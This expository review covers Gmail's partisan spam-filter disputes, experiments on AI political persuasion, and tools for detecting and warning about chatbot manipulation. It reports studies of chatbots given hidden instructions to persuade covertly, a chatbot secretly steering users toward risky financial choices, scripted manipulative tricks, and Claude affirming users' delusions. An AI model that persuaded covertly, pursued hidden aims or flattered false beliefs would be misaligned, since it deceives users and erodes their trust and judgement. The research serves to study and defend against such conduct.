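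Some of the results suggest a cause other than party. Gmail sent a larger share of either party's mail to spam in weeks when that party sent more (correlations of 0.45 for Democrats and 0.44 for Republicans, where 1 would be a perfect match). In an earlier four-month test with a single Gmail account, The Markup (2020) found large differences among candidates for the Democratic nomination. Gmail put 63% of Pete Buttigieg's emails in the primary inbox, but sent more than 90% of those from Bernie Sanders and Amy Klobuchar to a separate promotions tab.

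Iqbal and colleagues had no reason to think that the companies were trying to influence voters. They suggest that the filters may have learned from people who marked campaign mail as spam. If so, the partisan gap could reflect careless mailing by some campaigns or hostility to a party among the people who marked its mail. Hostility would be a real problem, because one group's dislike of a party would then keep the party's emails from people who had asked for them.

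The study is therefore good evidence that in 2020 the filters treated the two parties' mail very differently in new accounts. It doesn't show that party caused the difference, let alone that Google intended it. It also doesn't show how much mail ordinary voters missed, since hardly anyone signs up for 236 campaigns.

Google responded to charges of bias in 2025 by saying that its filters use signals such as users' spam reports and "apply equally to all senders, regardless of political ideology", as quoted in Townhall's *This New Study Indicates That Big Tech Is Suppressing GOP Voter Engagement* (2026). This may well be true, but it doesn't rule out the unequal results that Iqbal and colleagues measured, because a uniform rule can block far more of one party's mail if that party's senders get more complaints, for whatever reason.

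### Why the Republican Party lost in court

Republican committees cited the study in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), arguing that Google's filtering had in effect aided the Democrats. The commission dismissed the complaint. In October 2022 the Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google, alleging that Gmail had diverted its emails to junk folders for a short period each month from February to September. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026) reports that the district judge found no facts suggesting bad faith and called the claim "pure speculation".

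In *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026), three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the dismissal of the RNC's lawsuit on 16 January. The main reason was that Google provides filtering as a service to Gmail users, and the RNC had said it wasn't a Gmail user. It therefore couldn't sue under California's rules for companies that carry messages for the public, or under the state's civil rights law. It couldn't get an injunction either, because by its own account the problem had stopped in October 2022. The judges added that making Google owe senders a duty of care might discourage useful filtering. They didn't decide whether the filter had been biased.

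The ruling fits Gamba and colleagues' argument fairly well. The sender knows that its mail is going missing, but Google's customer is the recipient, who usually doesn't know.

There is a good reason to keep most of these disputes out of court, however. TechFreedom, a think tank that filed a brief in the case, warned that filtering would stop working if "any disgruntled third party" could sue over it, which would include spammers. An appeal process would have to be cheap enough for a small charity to use but strict enough to prevent spammers from obstructing the filter with objections.

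### One email, two fundraising links

In 2025 the argument moved from campaigns' own records to the links in their emails. Targeted Victory, a Republican consultancy, sent emails that were identical except for the fundraising link. According to Townhall, the version linking to WinRed went to the junk folder with a warning, while the version linking to ActBlue, the Democrats' platform, went to the inbox.

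On 28 August Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote to the head of Google's parent company, Alphabet. His letter, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail* (Ferguson, 2025), relied mainly on press coverage of these complaints. He argued that partisan filtering might be deceptive if it misled consumers in a way that mattered to them, or unfair if it caused them substantial harm that they couldn't reasonably avoid and that wasn't outweighed by any benefits. He warned that such filtering could lead to an investigation. Google again replied that its filters apply equally to everyone, according to TechRadar's *The FTC thinks Gmail is discriminating with “partisan” spam filters*.

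The consultancy's test is better controlled than the 2022 study in one respect, because the two emails had the same text. It shows that the filter responded to the link, but not why. WinRed's link could have had a bad record for reasons unrelated to politics.

Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Koli-Lõks, an Estonian company, received far more WinRed email than ActBlue email in its spam traps. Raymond Dijkxhoorn, who heads the blocklist SURBL, said that its traps showed the same pattern. He thought campaigns had harvested the addresses or, more likely, bought them. Many of the Estonian traps use previously owned domains, so out-of-date lists might explain some of the hits. SURBL was also defending its own decision to put WinRed on its blocklist.

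The drop in donations that Ellis and Powell found in the summer of 2025 affected Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo together. The cause was therefore more likely something the three services had in common, such as a shared blocklist or how the emails reached people, than a political decision inside Google.

On 20 August, SURBL told WinRed that it would remove WinRed from the list, but didn't explain why it had been there. Google also stopped using SURBL's data, according to a *New York Post* report that the Alex Horton Blog (2025) reposted. Google said a review had found its own protections to be the most effective. WinRed could at least find out who ran the blocklist and ask to be removed, but by dropping the list, Google moved more of the decision into its own classifier, which is even harder for a sender to appeal against.

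### A separate route for campaigns

In August 2026 Google announced a programme that lets political senders bypass Gmail's spam filter, starting on 8 September. According to *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters* (Greenwood, 2026), a candidate, party or political committee must be registered with the FEC or a state or local election authority, pass identity and background checks, and have no more than 0.3% of its emails marked as spam by users over 14 days. Google ran a similar pilot from 2022 to early 2023, and during the lawsuit it pointed out that the RNC hadn't joined the pilot.

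Other bulk senders also have to keep spam reports below 0.3%, but meeting that limit doesn't get them past the filter. A campaign in the programme that sends a million emails can have nearly 3,000 people report it as spam and still reach the inbox. Kenneth Pennington, a Democratic strategist, called the programme a "VIP lane" and blamed Republican pressure. Some Democrats also worried about "scam PACs", committees that raise money for politics but spend little of it on campaigns. Such a committee could pass the programme's checks, because they establish who a sender is.

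Republicans got very little from the courts. The changes they wanted came after several years of public complaints, a letter from a regulator and a threat of investigation, though Google hasn't said that it gave in to pressure. A small newsletter that Gmail blocks by mistake can't apply that kind of pressure. If this is how senders now contest filtering decisions, mainly those with political influence can still do so.

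The programme could also produce better evidence about bias than the earlier studies. When a filter junks most of a campaign's mail, few people see it to report it, so the campaign can blame the filter. Once the mail reaches the inbox, recipients can decide for themselves whether to report it. If Google published each verified sender's spam-report rate, outsiders could compare campaigns from both parties under the same filtering rules and see whether Republican mail draws more complaints.

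## How does AI persuasion differ from spam?

AI systems already write much of the spam that Barracuda detects, but they have had their largest measured effects on people's opinions in conversations, where a chatbot spends several minutes answering one person's objections. People often start these conversations themselves, with an assistant they chose. The hard part for anyone else who wants to persuade them with a chatbot is getting them to talk to it.

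### How far a conversation moves people

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers pay people to rate how much they agree with a statement, have a chatbot argue for or against it, and ask for the rating again. They compare the results with those of a control group that didn't hear the argument. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used this design with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

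OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it had written. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) showed in three experiments with 4,829 people that messages can still persuade people without a conversation.

Chatbots have recently become more persuasive than people, at least in writing. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that a chatbot was about as persuasive as a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), newer chatbots were more persuasive than a human advocate's shorter video.

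*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters picked the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize. They moved people's ratings by 8.3 points out of 100, while the AI systems moved them by about 13. The debaters who returned moved ratings by only 9.7 points, even after two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them.

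Views on well-known candidates seem harder to change. In a *Nature* study by Lin and colleagues, about six minutes of chat with an AI moved American voters by nearly four points out of 100 on the 2024 presidential race, but by nearly fifteen on a ballot measure (Petrova, 2025, *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*). The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

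AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people after a chat whether they would sign a real petition with their name and email address. A separate experiment, in the contest with experts, measured how much of a £1 bonus people gave to Save the Children.

| Experiment | People | Effect right afterwards | What remained later |
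|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), 19 models | 76,977 | 8.3 points out of 100, or 10.6 if told to use facts | 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect after a month |
| Chen and colleagues, tuition | 5,198 | 0.36 points on a five-point scale | 0.21 points after five weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), opinions | 4,055 | About 13 points out of 100 | 1.9 points after five to ten months |
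| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), donations | 2,888 | 21 pence more out of £1 | Nothing detectable after four and a half months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), petitions | 14,779 | 13 and 20 more signatures per 100 people, in two studies | – |

The effects of AI persuasion fade a lot but don't vanish quickly. The petition study gives a reason not to use changes in opinion as a measure of changes in behaviour, because the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

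### Does it help to know the person?

The evidence on tailoring arguments to the individual is mixed. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents also received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, job status and politics. With these details, GPT-4 raised the odds of a participant agreeing more with the opposing side by 81%, compared with a human opponent who lacked them. Without them, GPT-4 had no statistically significant advantage. Human opponents did not detectably benefit from having the details.

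In a 2025 study with far more participants, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added only 0.43 points out of 100 on average, and never more than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues' *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) also found that tailored messages weren't clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

Part of the disagreement may come from message length. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it couldn't persuade people by listing many facts, and choosing the right argument may have mattered more. Their estimate also has a wide plausible range, from 26% to 161%. On present evidence, knowing a few demographic details about someone makes a long conversation little more persuasive. These tests are weaker evidence about an assistant that has talked with someone for months.

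### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came closer to that situation in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had registered voters in three American states use it for four weeks to get to know it. Participants who already used AI could bring a summary of their preferences from their usual assistant. The researchers then divided 3,160 people into groups for eight more weeks.

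One group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of the policy.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical ballot, the covert chatbot would have gained about one percentage point for its side, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would have gained 21 points.

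The covert chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics partway through to create more openings. Rarity was only part of the problem, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 among people the covert arguments did reach. Passing remarks are probably weak persuasion. In conversations where the policy came up, the covert chatbot spent a median of 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open chat.

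In a less reassuring side experiment, the researchers paid participants during the first four weeks to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some people a favourable picture and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. A slanted assistant can apparently have a fairly lasting effect on opinions when the conversation is about the subject of its slant.

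### What ten minutes of conversation costs

A ten-minute persuasive conversation used to require a human persuader. In the 2026 contest, Hackenburg and colleagues paid ordinary people £12 an hour to act as persuaders and professional canvassers £140, so ten minutes cost £2 with an ordinary person and about £23 with a canvasser. The price of the same conversation with a chatbot can be estimated from OpenAI's current price list, *Flagship models*.

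OpenAI charges by the token, a fragment of a word. Five chatbot replies of 294 words each, the average length in that contest, come to about 2,000 tokens. The model also processes its instructions and the conversation so far before each reply, which adds up to roughly 10,000 tokens.

| Model | Price per million tokens, in and out | Ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 and $40 | 16 cents |
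| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 and $10 | 4 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna, at a discounted rate | $0.05 and $0.25 | 0.1 cents |
| GPT-Live 1.1, by voice | $0.05 a minute instead | 50 cents |

At the $25 an hour that Rao and Reiley used for spam, the person's ten minutes are worth $4.17. That is 26 times the sender's computing cost with Astra and about 4,000 times with Luna, though any hidden reasoning before the replies would cost extra. For comparison, one second spent deleting a spam message is worth more than a thousand times what the message cost to send.

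These sums leave out the cost of finding someone to talk to. Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements that invited people to chat with their bot, and got 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.63 in advertising and about five cents in computing. Adding Astra's 16 cents to the advertising brings the sender's cost to $3.79, nearly as much as the person's ten minutes are worth. The sender may well spend more than the person, since the 55 conversations include anyone who typed even one message.

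Offering people a dollar reduced the total cost to $2.64 per conversation, but only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement with that offer wrote at least two messages. Cheaper models would do little to lower the cost, because even free computing would have saved only five cents per conversation.

Human attention also limits how many people a chatbot can try to persuade. It can hold a million conversations at once only if a million people are willing to spend several minutes talking to it, including those who end up unmoved. A spammer, by contrast, needs hardly any attention from the millions of people who don't buy.

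### Spam, bots and assistants compared

AI persuasion has a lot in common with spam when an AI system contacts strangers, but much less when it comes from an assistant that someone uses every day.

| | Spam | AI that contacts strangers | Assistant the person chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per contact | About $0.000006 | A fraction of a cent to open, up to 50 cents for ten minutes | The same computing, but no cost to find the person |
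| Near-identical copies | Up to millions | Perhaps the opening message | Only the hidden instructions |
| Personal details | Usually a name at most | Whatever the sender can buy or look up | The person's own past conversations |
| Many turns | No | If the person replies | Yes |
| Payload | Link, attachment or account number | Needed for money or a signature, but not for a change of opinion | The same |
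| Did the receiver ask for it? | No | No | Yes, for the conversation but not for the slant |

A spam filter can look up a link in a blocklist, but a message meant only to change someone's vote doesn't need a link. The voter can act on the argument weeks later in a polling booth. A message seeking a donation or a signature does have to direct people somewhere. Participants in the petition experiment had to go to a separate website to sign, and a blocklist can cover such a site as easily as it covers an online pharmacy.

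Each of the covert chatbot's conversations was different, but one set of instructions produced them all, so some repetition remains. Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders could look for changes to a chatbot's instructions by regularly asking it the same questions and comparing the answers. This is more like a spam trap than a filter, since it can reveal a campaign but doesn't protect the person talking to the chatbot at that moment.

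### Where could a filter stand?

Spam has to pass through a server that is run on the receiver's behalf and can reject it. So does an AI system's first message when it starts a conversation by email or text, and a filter that blocks that message prevents the rest of the conversation. Much of the existing defence against spam would therefore apply, although a bot that writes to only a few people could get past it.

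Spam comes from an outside sender, so the recipient's mail provider can filter it before delivery. The company that runs an AI assistant both writes and delivers the assistant's answers, so a filter would have to run on the person's own device, or the company would have to police itself. Refusing all contact works against a stranger, but with an assistant it would also mean giving up a tool the person wants.

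The definition of spam doesn't help much with persuasion by AI assistants, because it depends on the message being unsolicited. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users hadn't asked about it, so it was at least similar to spam, and it was easy to notice. But if someone asks an assistant about a policy, the answer is solicited even if it has a slant that the person doesn't want and may not notice.

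This also weakens user reports, the training labels that made email filters so good. People who had used the covert chatbot rated it as trying harder to persuade them, but by only 0.13 points on a five-point scale. In the contest with experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that it had "lied or made things up". A "report manipulation" button would therefore collect much less reliable judgements than the "report spam" button does, even if a machine could detect manipulation on its own.

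### Volume and adaptation inside a conversation

AI can write much more than a person even within a single conversation. In the 2026 contest, the AI systems answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. The AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. Checking all of them would take well over an hour if each took two minutes.

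The AI seems to have won mainly because it made so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the debaters who had studied it. The Lin study also supports this explanation, since Petrova reports that chatbots lost more than half of their persuasive power when they couldn't use facts.

Slowing the chatbot down could be a defence that doesn't require anyone to judge what it writes, but the slowed AI was still as persuasive as a well-prepared champion debater. People who use an assistant for ordinary work also generally want full answers quickly.

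A chatbot can also adapt faster than a spammer, because it can change its argument after every message the person types instead of waiting for the next mailing. Its operator can also train it on what worked with other people. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model that predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. For models that AI companies had already trained extensively, the average gain was only 0.6 points.

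To train a chatbot this way, the sender has to find out who changed their mind. Researchers learn this from questionnaires and sellers from purchases, but someone trying to influence an election has no such record for each voter. The receivers may have the bigger problem. Email users learn from one another's spam reports through a shared filter, but each person who talks to a chatbot sees only their own conversation. Usually only the operator could compare all the conversations, and in the worrying case the operator is also the persuader.

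### The case for worrying less

There are good reasons to doubt that chatbots will change many votes. People seldom discuss politics with them. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, of American conversations in late September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for a recommendation on how to vote. People who do raise politics are probably the most politically engaged, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

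The experiments also measure what happens once a conversation takes place, and researchers paid most of the participants to have one. Chen and colleagues noticed that people who came through advertisements were less willing to engage than paid survey participants. They estimated that gaining a vote costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements, but this much-quoted comparison depends heavily on how one adjusts for such differences.

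For the advertisements, though, they assumed that only 1% of the laboratory effect would carry over to real life, the lowest guess among the 12 experts they consulted, while for the chatbot they assumed that all of it would. With the experts' median guess of 14%, the advertisements would have cost about $7 per vote, far less than the chatbot.

Covert persuasion also carries a commercial risk. People in the covert group were somewhat less willing to keep using the chatbot or recommend it to a friend. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less successful at correcting people's mistakes about economics when they thought it was politically biased. A company that pushes harder may lose both users and influence. Telling people only that they are talking to an AI does not protect them in the same way. In Chen and colleagues' experiment,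 a chatbot that said it was an AI was as persuasive as one that posed as a human.

Persuasion can also leave people better informed. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The average reduction across nine trials of AI dialogues was 0.45 standard deviations, larger than the effect of the open conversation about basic income. A filter that blocked everything persuasive would also block these corrections.

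But later experiments have used AI to persuade people that conspiracy theories are true. David Rand, a co-author of several of these studies, told Science News that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". Persuasiveness depends on the number of claims, and a model that makes more claims tends to get more of them wrong. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, 81% of all claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. For the most persuasive version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% with other instructions to 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence.

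The small average effects are reassuring mainly about elections, where a persuader has to sway a great many people, and even there one percentage point could decide a close race. They are much less reassuring about fraud, because an AI that persuades almost nobody can still be very profitable, as spam can, if the few people it does persuade have enough to lose.

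## Can a machine recognise manipulation and help people resist it?

In short experiments, machine warnings have made people less likely to believe or do what a manipulative chatbot was steering them towards. Recognising the manipulation is harder. The most effective warnings came from software that could read the chatbot's plans, which an outside defender couldn't do. Detectors that work only from the text make many mistakes and have a much poorer supply of training labels than spam filters had.

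### Why a "report manipulation" button would mislead a detector

People who click "report spam" are usually right that a message is spam. But manipulation works best on people who don't notice it, so someone who has fallen for it may not report it and may even thank the sender.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave the user with false beliefs, such as those where Claude agreed that the government was plotting against the user. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this got more thumbs-up than average, as did those in which a user had clearly come to believe something false. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice,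 but many of those users had already written that they regretted it.

Many of these people had sought Claude's agreement, so this wasn't a campaign by an outside sender. But a deliberate manipulator would also want to leave people satisfied, so a detector that learned from their ratings would get worse. Under the updating rule for logistic regression, the weight of each feature in a conversation changes by δ × (label − p), where p is the detector's estimate of the probability that the conversation is manipulative. If p is 0.9 for a manipulative conversation, and the user gives it a thumbs-up that the system records as a label of 0, each of those weights falls by 0.9δ. The detector would gradually learn to ignore successful manipulation and catch only clumsy attempts. Its operator might not notice, because a test that used the same users' labels would count the misses as correct.

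Even people who have a button for reporting manipulation and a reason to look for it rarely report it. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot that used ten manipulative tricks. Participants could flag any message, but 80% didn't flag a single trick. They flagged flattery 4% of the time and followed the suggestion that came with it 77% of the time.

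### Other sources of labels

Experts could label conversations instead, but this takes far more work than collecting clicks. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) trained student volunteers, kept only those who scored at least 85% on a test of 100 dialogues, and had three of them label each new dialogue.

Even careful labellers disagree about which messages are manipulative. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 if people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. In a study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, two researchers gave the same answer for 90.7% of 150 chatbot messages. Each had marked about 31% of the messages as manipulative, so they would have agreed on about 57% by chance. Kappa is their agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which is (90.7 − 57) / (100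 − 57), or 0.78.

Agreement was lower in three other projects. In *MentalManip* (2024) and *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), people labelled dialogues for signs of mental manipulation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), Smith, Eslami and colleagues labelled 100 replies from a chatbot with a hidden aim.

| What people labelled | Kappa | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot messages, some with scripted tricks | 0.78 | Poonsiriwong and colleagues |
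| Dialogues | 0.60 | *MentalManip* |
| Conversations among several people | 0.43 | *SELF-PERCEPT* |
| Replies from a chatbot with a hidden aim | 0.35 to 0.49 | Smith and colleagues |

The chatbot with scripted tricks was probably the easiest case, because it used only five kinds of trick and its instructions made them fairly blatant. The students who labelled dialogues for *SELF-PERCEPT* had the most trouble with accusation, denial and feigned innocence, which can sound like what honest people say when they are innocent. When two experts disagree about a message, a detector cannot match both of their judgements.

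People may give better labels once they know what the sender wanted. When Smith and colleagues revealed the chatbot's hidden aim at the end of their experiment, participants rated its advice lower. But somebody has to discover the aim first, and Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had adopted false beliefs went on believing them. People who do regret following an AI's advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

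A defender can also check factual claims, which are true or false regardless of how the listener feels about them. This helps against a persuader who makes things up, but not against one who misleads by selecting which facts to present. In the Paris task, the chatbot described one hotel warmly in two or three sentences and its rival in one plain sentence. A fact-checker might find nothing wrong with either description. Honest persuaders also get facts wrong, so a false claim is only weak evidence of manipulation.

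Fraud provides the clearest labels, because a victim eventually finds that the money is gone. A bank could pass on the messages that led to the payment, and a detector could learn from them to protect the scammer's next targets. These labels come too late for the first victim, and no similar label exists for a voter who changed their mind after a slanted conversation.

### Most alarms are false when manipulation is rare

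Suppose a detector catches 99% of manipulative messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 45% of messages are manipulative, matching spam's share of email in Kaspersky's figures for 2025, then in every 10,000 messages the detector flags 4,455 of the 4,500 manipulative ones and 55 of the 5,500 others, so 98.8% of its alarms are right. If only 1% are manipulative, it flags 99 of the 100 manipulative messages and 99 of the 9,900 others, so half of its alarms are false even though its error rates are the same.

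The table adds two other detectors. One has the error rates Cormack gave for a good spam filter. Poonsiriwong and colleagues used the other to warn people during the chatbot tasks. Among people who could dismiss its warnings, it caught about 87% of the scripted tricks and flagged 23% of the ordinary messages.

| Share of messages that are bad | Right alarms: 99% caught, 1% wrongly flagged | Right alarms: 98% caught, 0.2% wrongly flagged | Right alarms: 87% caught, 23% wrongly flagged |
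|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 76% |
| 1% | 50% | 83% | 4% |
| 0.076% | 7% | 27% | 0.3% |

The lowest base rate in the table is the share of Claude conversations in which Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of distorted beliefs. The real detector judged single messages, so its column only roughly indicates how it would perform on whole conversations. For nine in ten alarms to be correct when 1% of messages are bad, a detector that catches 99% of the bad messages could wrongly flag only about one good message in 900.

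Nobody knows the base rate of manipulation, partly because it depends so much on the definition. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a benchmark that found manipulative patterns in roughly half of its conversations with 14 models. The benchmark counted flattery and favouring a brand as manipulative, though both are much milder than confirming a delusion.

If a defender concentrated on subjects where problems are common, a larger share of its alarms would be right. About 8% of the Claude conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1% of those on software development. With a base rate of 8%, about 90% of the alarms from the 99% detector would be right.

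### Blocking an argument costs more than blocking an advertisement

Readers lose almost nothing when a filter sends an advertisement for pills to the junk folder, but hiding a good argument from them makes them less able to judge the question. They can't object, because they never saw the argument.

A detector also can't use persuasiveness to distinguish honest arguments from dishonest ones. According to *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), an AI changed people's beliefs about as much when it argued for conspiracy theories as when it argued against them.

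Detectors that look for particular persuasion techniques have a similar problem, because accurate advice can use them too. A common list includes appeals to authority, fear and values. A doctor who correctly tells a patient that most specialists agree smoking will kill them uses at least two of these.

Androutsopoulos and colleagues' rule for spam can help a defender decide what to do about an alarm. If withholding a good message is nine times as bad as letting a manipulative one through, the defender should block a message only when the probability of manipulation is above 0.9. When 1% of messages are manipulative, a message flagged by the 99% detector has only a 0.5 probability of being manipulative, so the alarm wouldn't justify blocking it.

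A warning does less harm to an honest message. If wrongly attaching one is only a quarter as bad as missing a manipulative message, the threshold drops to 0.2. The same alarm would then justify a warning, but not at a base rate of 0.076%.

### How accurate are detectors that read the text?

In *Proactive Defense*, Volkova, Dupree and colleagues (2025) built a compound AI system, with separate components that detect persuasion techniques, rewrite the text and measure the result. They tested the detector on synthetic text with 23 techniques and scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the detector catches most cases and raises few false alarms.

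GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, scored above 0.90 on most techniques in its best setting. Appeals to authority and fear, which honest speakers also use, were generally easy to detect. But several models scored below 0.20 on red herrings, attacks on someone's reputation and phrases that shut down discussion, some of which mainly distract the reader.

Small changes to the instructions had large effects on the scores. Mistral 7B, a small model, rose from 0.26 to 0.90 on appeals to authority when the researchers also asked how confident it was. A version of Google's Gemma fell from 1.00 to 0.53 on false dilemmas when they added a description of each technique. These models are now old, and current ones would presumably do better. But text written to demonstrate a named technique is likely to be easier to classify than ordinary persuasion, where most messages contain no trick and people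 disagree about the rest.

Manipulation has been harder to detect in conversations. Smith and colleagues tried using a language model to detect it in their 100 chatbot replies, but gave up because the model's agreement with the human labellers (kappa) was between 0.01 and 0.11, hardly better than chance.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues had more success, again with more blatant tricks. They tested nine publicly downloadable models on 90 messages each. The best, Llama 3.3 70B, agreed with the script 92% of the time, but this dropped to about 80% in the experiment itself, and most of its errors were false alarms. The worst caught every trick but also flagged 54 of the 60 ordinary messages, so a detector's catch rate means very little without its false positive rate.

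### Do warnings change what people believe and do?

The strongest result comes from Smith and colleagues' DISARM interface. They had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on a subject such as managing money, where it might secretly steer them toward high-risk decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, these participants saw a tag on each reply that used a manipulative tactic, and could click it to see the manipulative phrase and the hidden aim it might serve.

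People's belief in the statement the chatbot was promoting rose by 15.3 points out of 100 without warnings and by 3.3 points with them, or 78% less. The warnings helped even though participants challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5% of their messages and carried on without any resistance in about 40%.

The tags were unusually accurate because they showed the tactic and aim that the chatbot itself had chosen before each reply. The 78% is therefore an estimate of how well warnings work when detection is nearly perfect. Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether people would have rejected honest advice just as readily if the software had wrongly tagged it.

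*AI Watchdog* used a real detector, which raised some false alarms. A cartoon dog beside the chat barked when the software flagged possible manipulation. People who could dismiss the warning followed 53.7% of the chatbot's manipulative suggestions, while people with no help followed 71.7%. Half of the people without help chose a hotel that was more expensive and had worse reviews than the alternative, compared with 13% of those with the dog.

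| Help from AI Watchdog | Manipulative suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise beforehand | 59.3% |

Only the dismissible warning differed significantly from no help. This is weak evidence that it works better than a briefing, because each group had only 30 people and all four kinds of help had effects in the same direction. The table covers only manipulative suggestions, so it doesn't show whether the warnings also put people off good ones.

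DISARM's warnings changed people's choices without making them more likely to flag a trick or report one afterwards. Conversely, Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which people correctly recognised that an assistant was steering them toward a product and still often chose it. In another experiment, fewer than a quarter of shoppers noticed the steering, and "Sponsored" labels made no significant difference. A label that only names the sender's interest may be too easy to overlook, whereas DISARM interrupted people and showed them the suspect phrase.

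### Fact-checks help, even when they are wrong

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) describes two experiments in which 705 Americans discussed headlines with an AI fact-checker. They came to trust false headlines less and true ones more, largely regardless of whether the AI shared their politics. They also changed their minds when the AI was wrong or had reached no conclusion.

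An earlier experiment shows that a detector can be good at spotting falsehoods and still do little to help people. As *Beyond AI advice* (2026) recounts, DeVerna and colleagues showed people political headlines with fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines but only 15% of the true ones, calling 20% of the true ones false and giving uncertain answers on the other 65%. Its overall accuracy on an even mix of true and false headlines was about 52%. According to *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025), the fact-checks had small or even negative effects on what people intended to share.

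Models with web search do much better. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) connected GPT-4o to a search engine, and it correctly classified 49 of 55 news items, each a headline with a picture. The researchers dropped the six it got wrong and had people discuss the others with it. People's accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points. When they started out wrong, they changed their answer in 81% of conversations. Dropping those six items made the help look somewhat better than it would be in ordinary use.

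### A second AI that argues the other side

A defender doesn't have to decide who is right if it can make sure the person hears both sides, an arrangement researchers call debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments on debate with 507 people in total. The questions were about unfamiliar developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of two answers, in three turns of up to 100 words.

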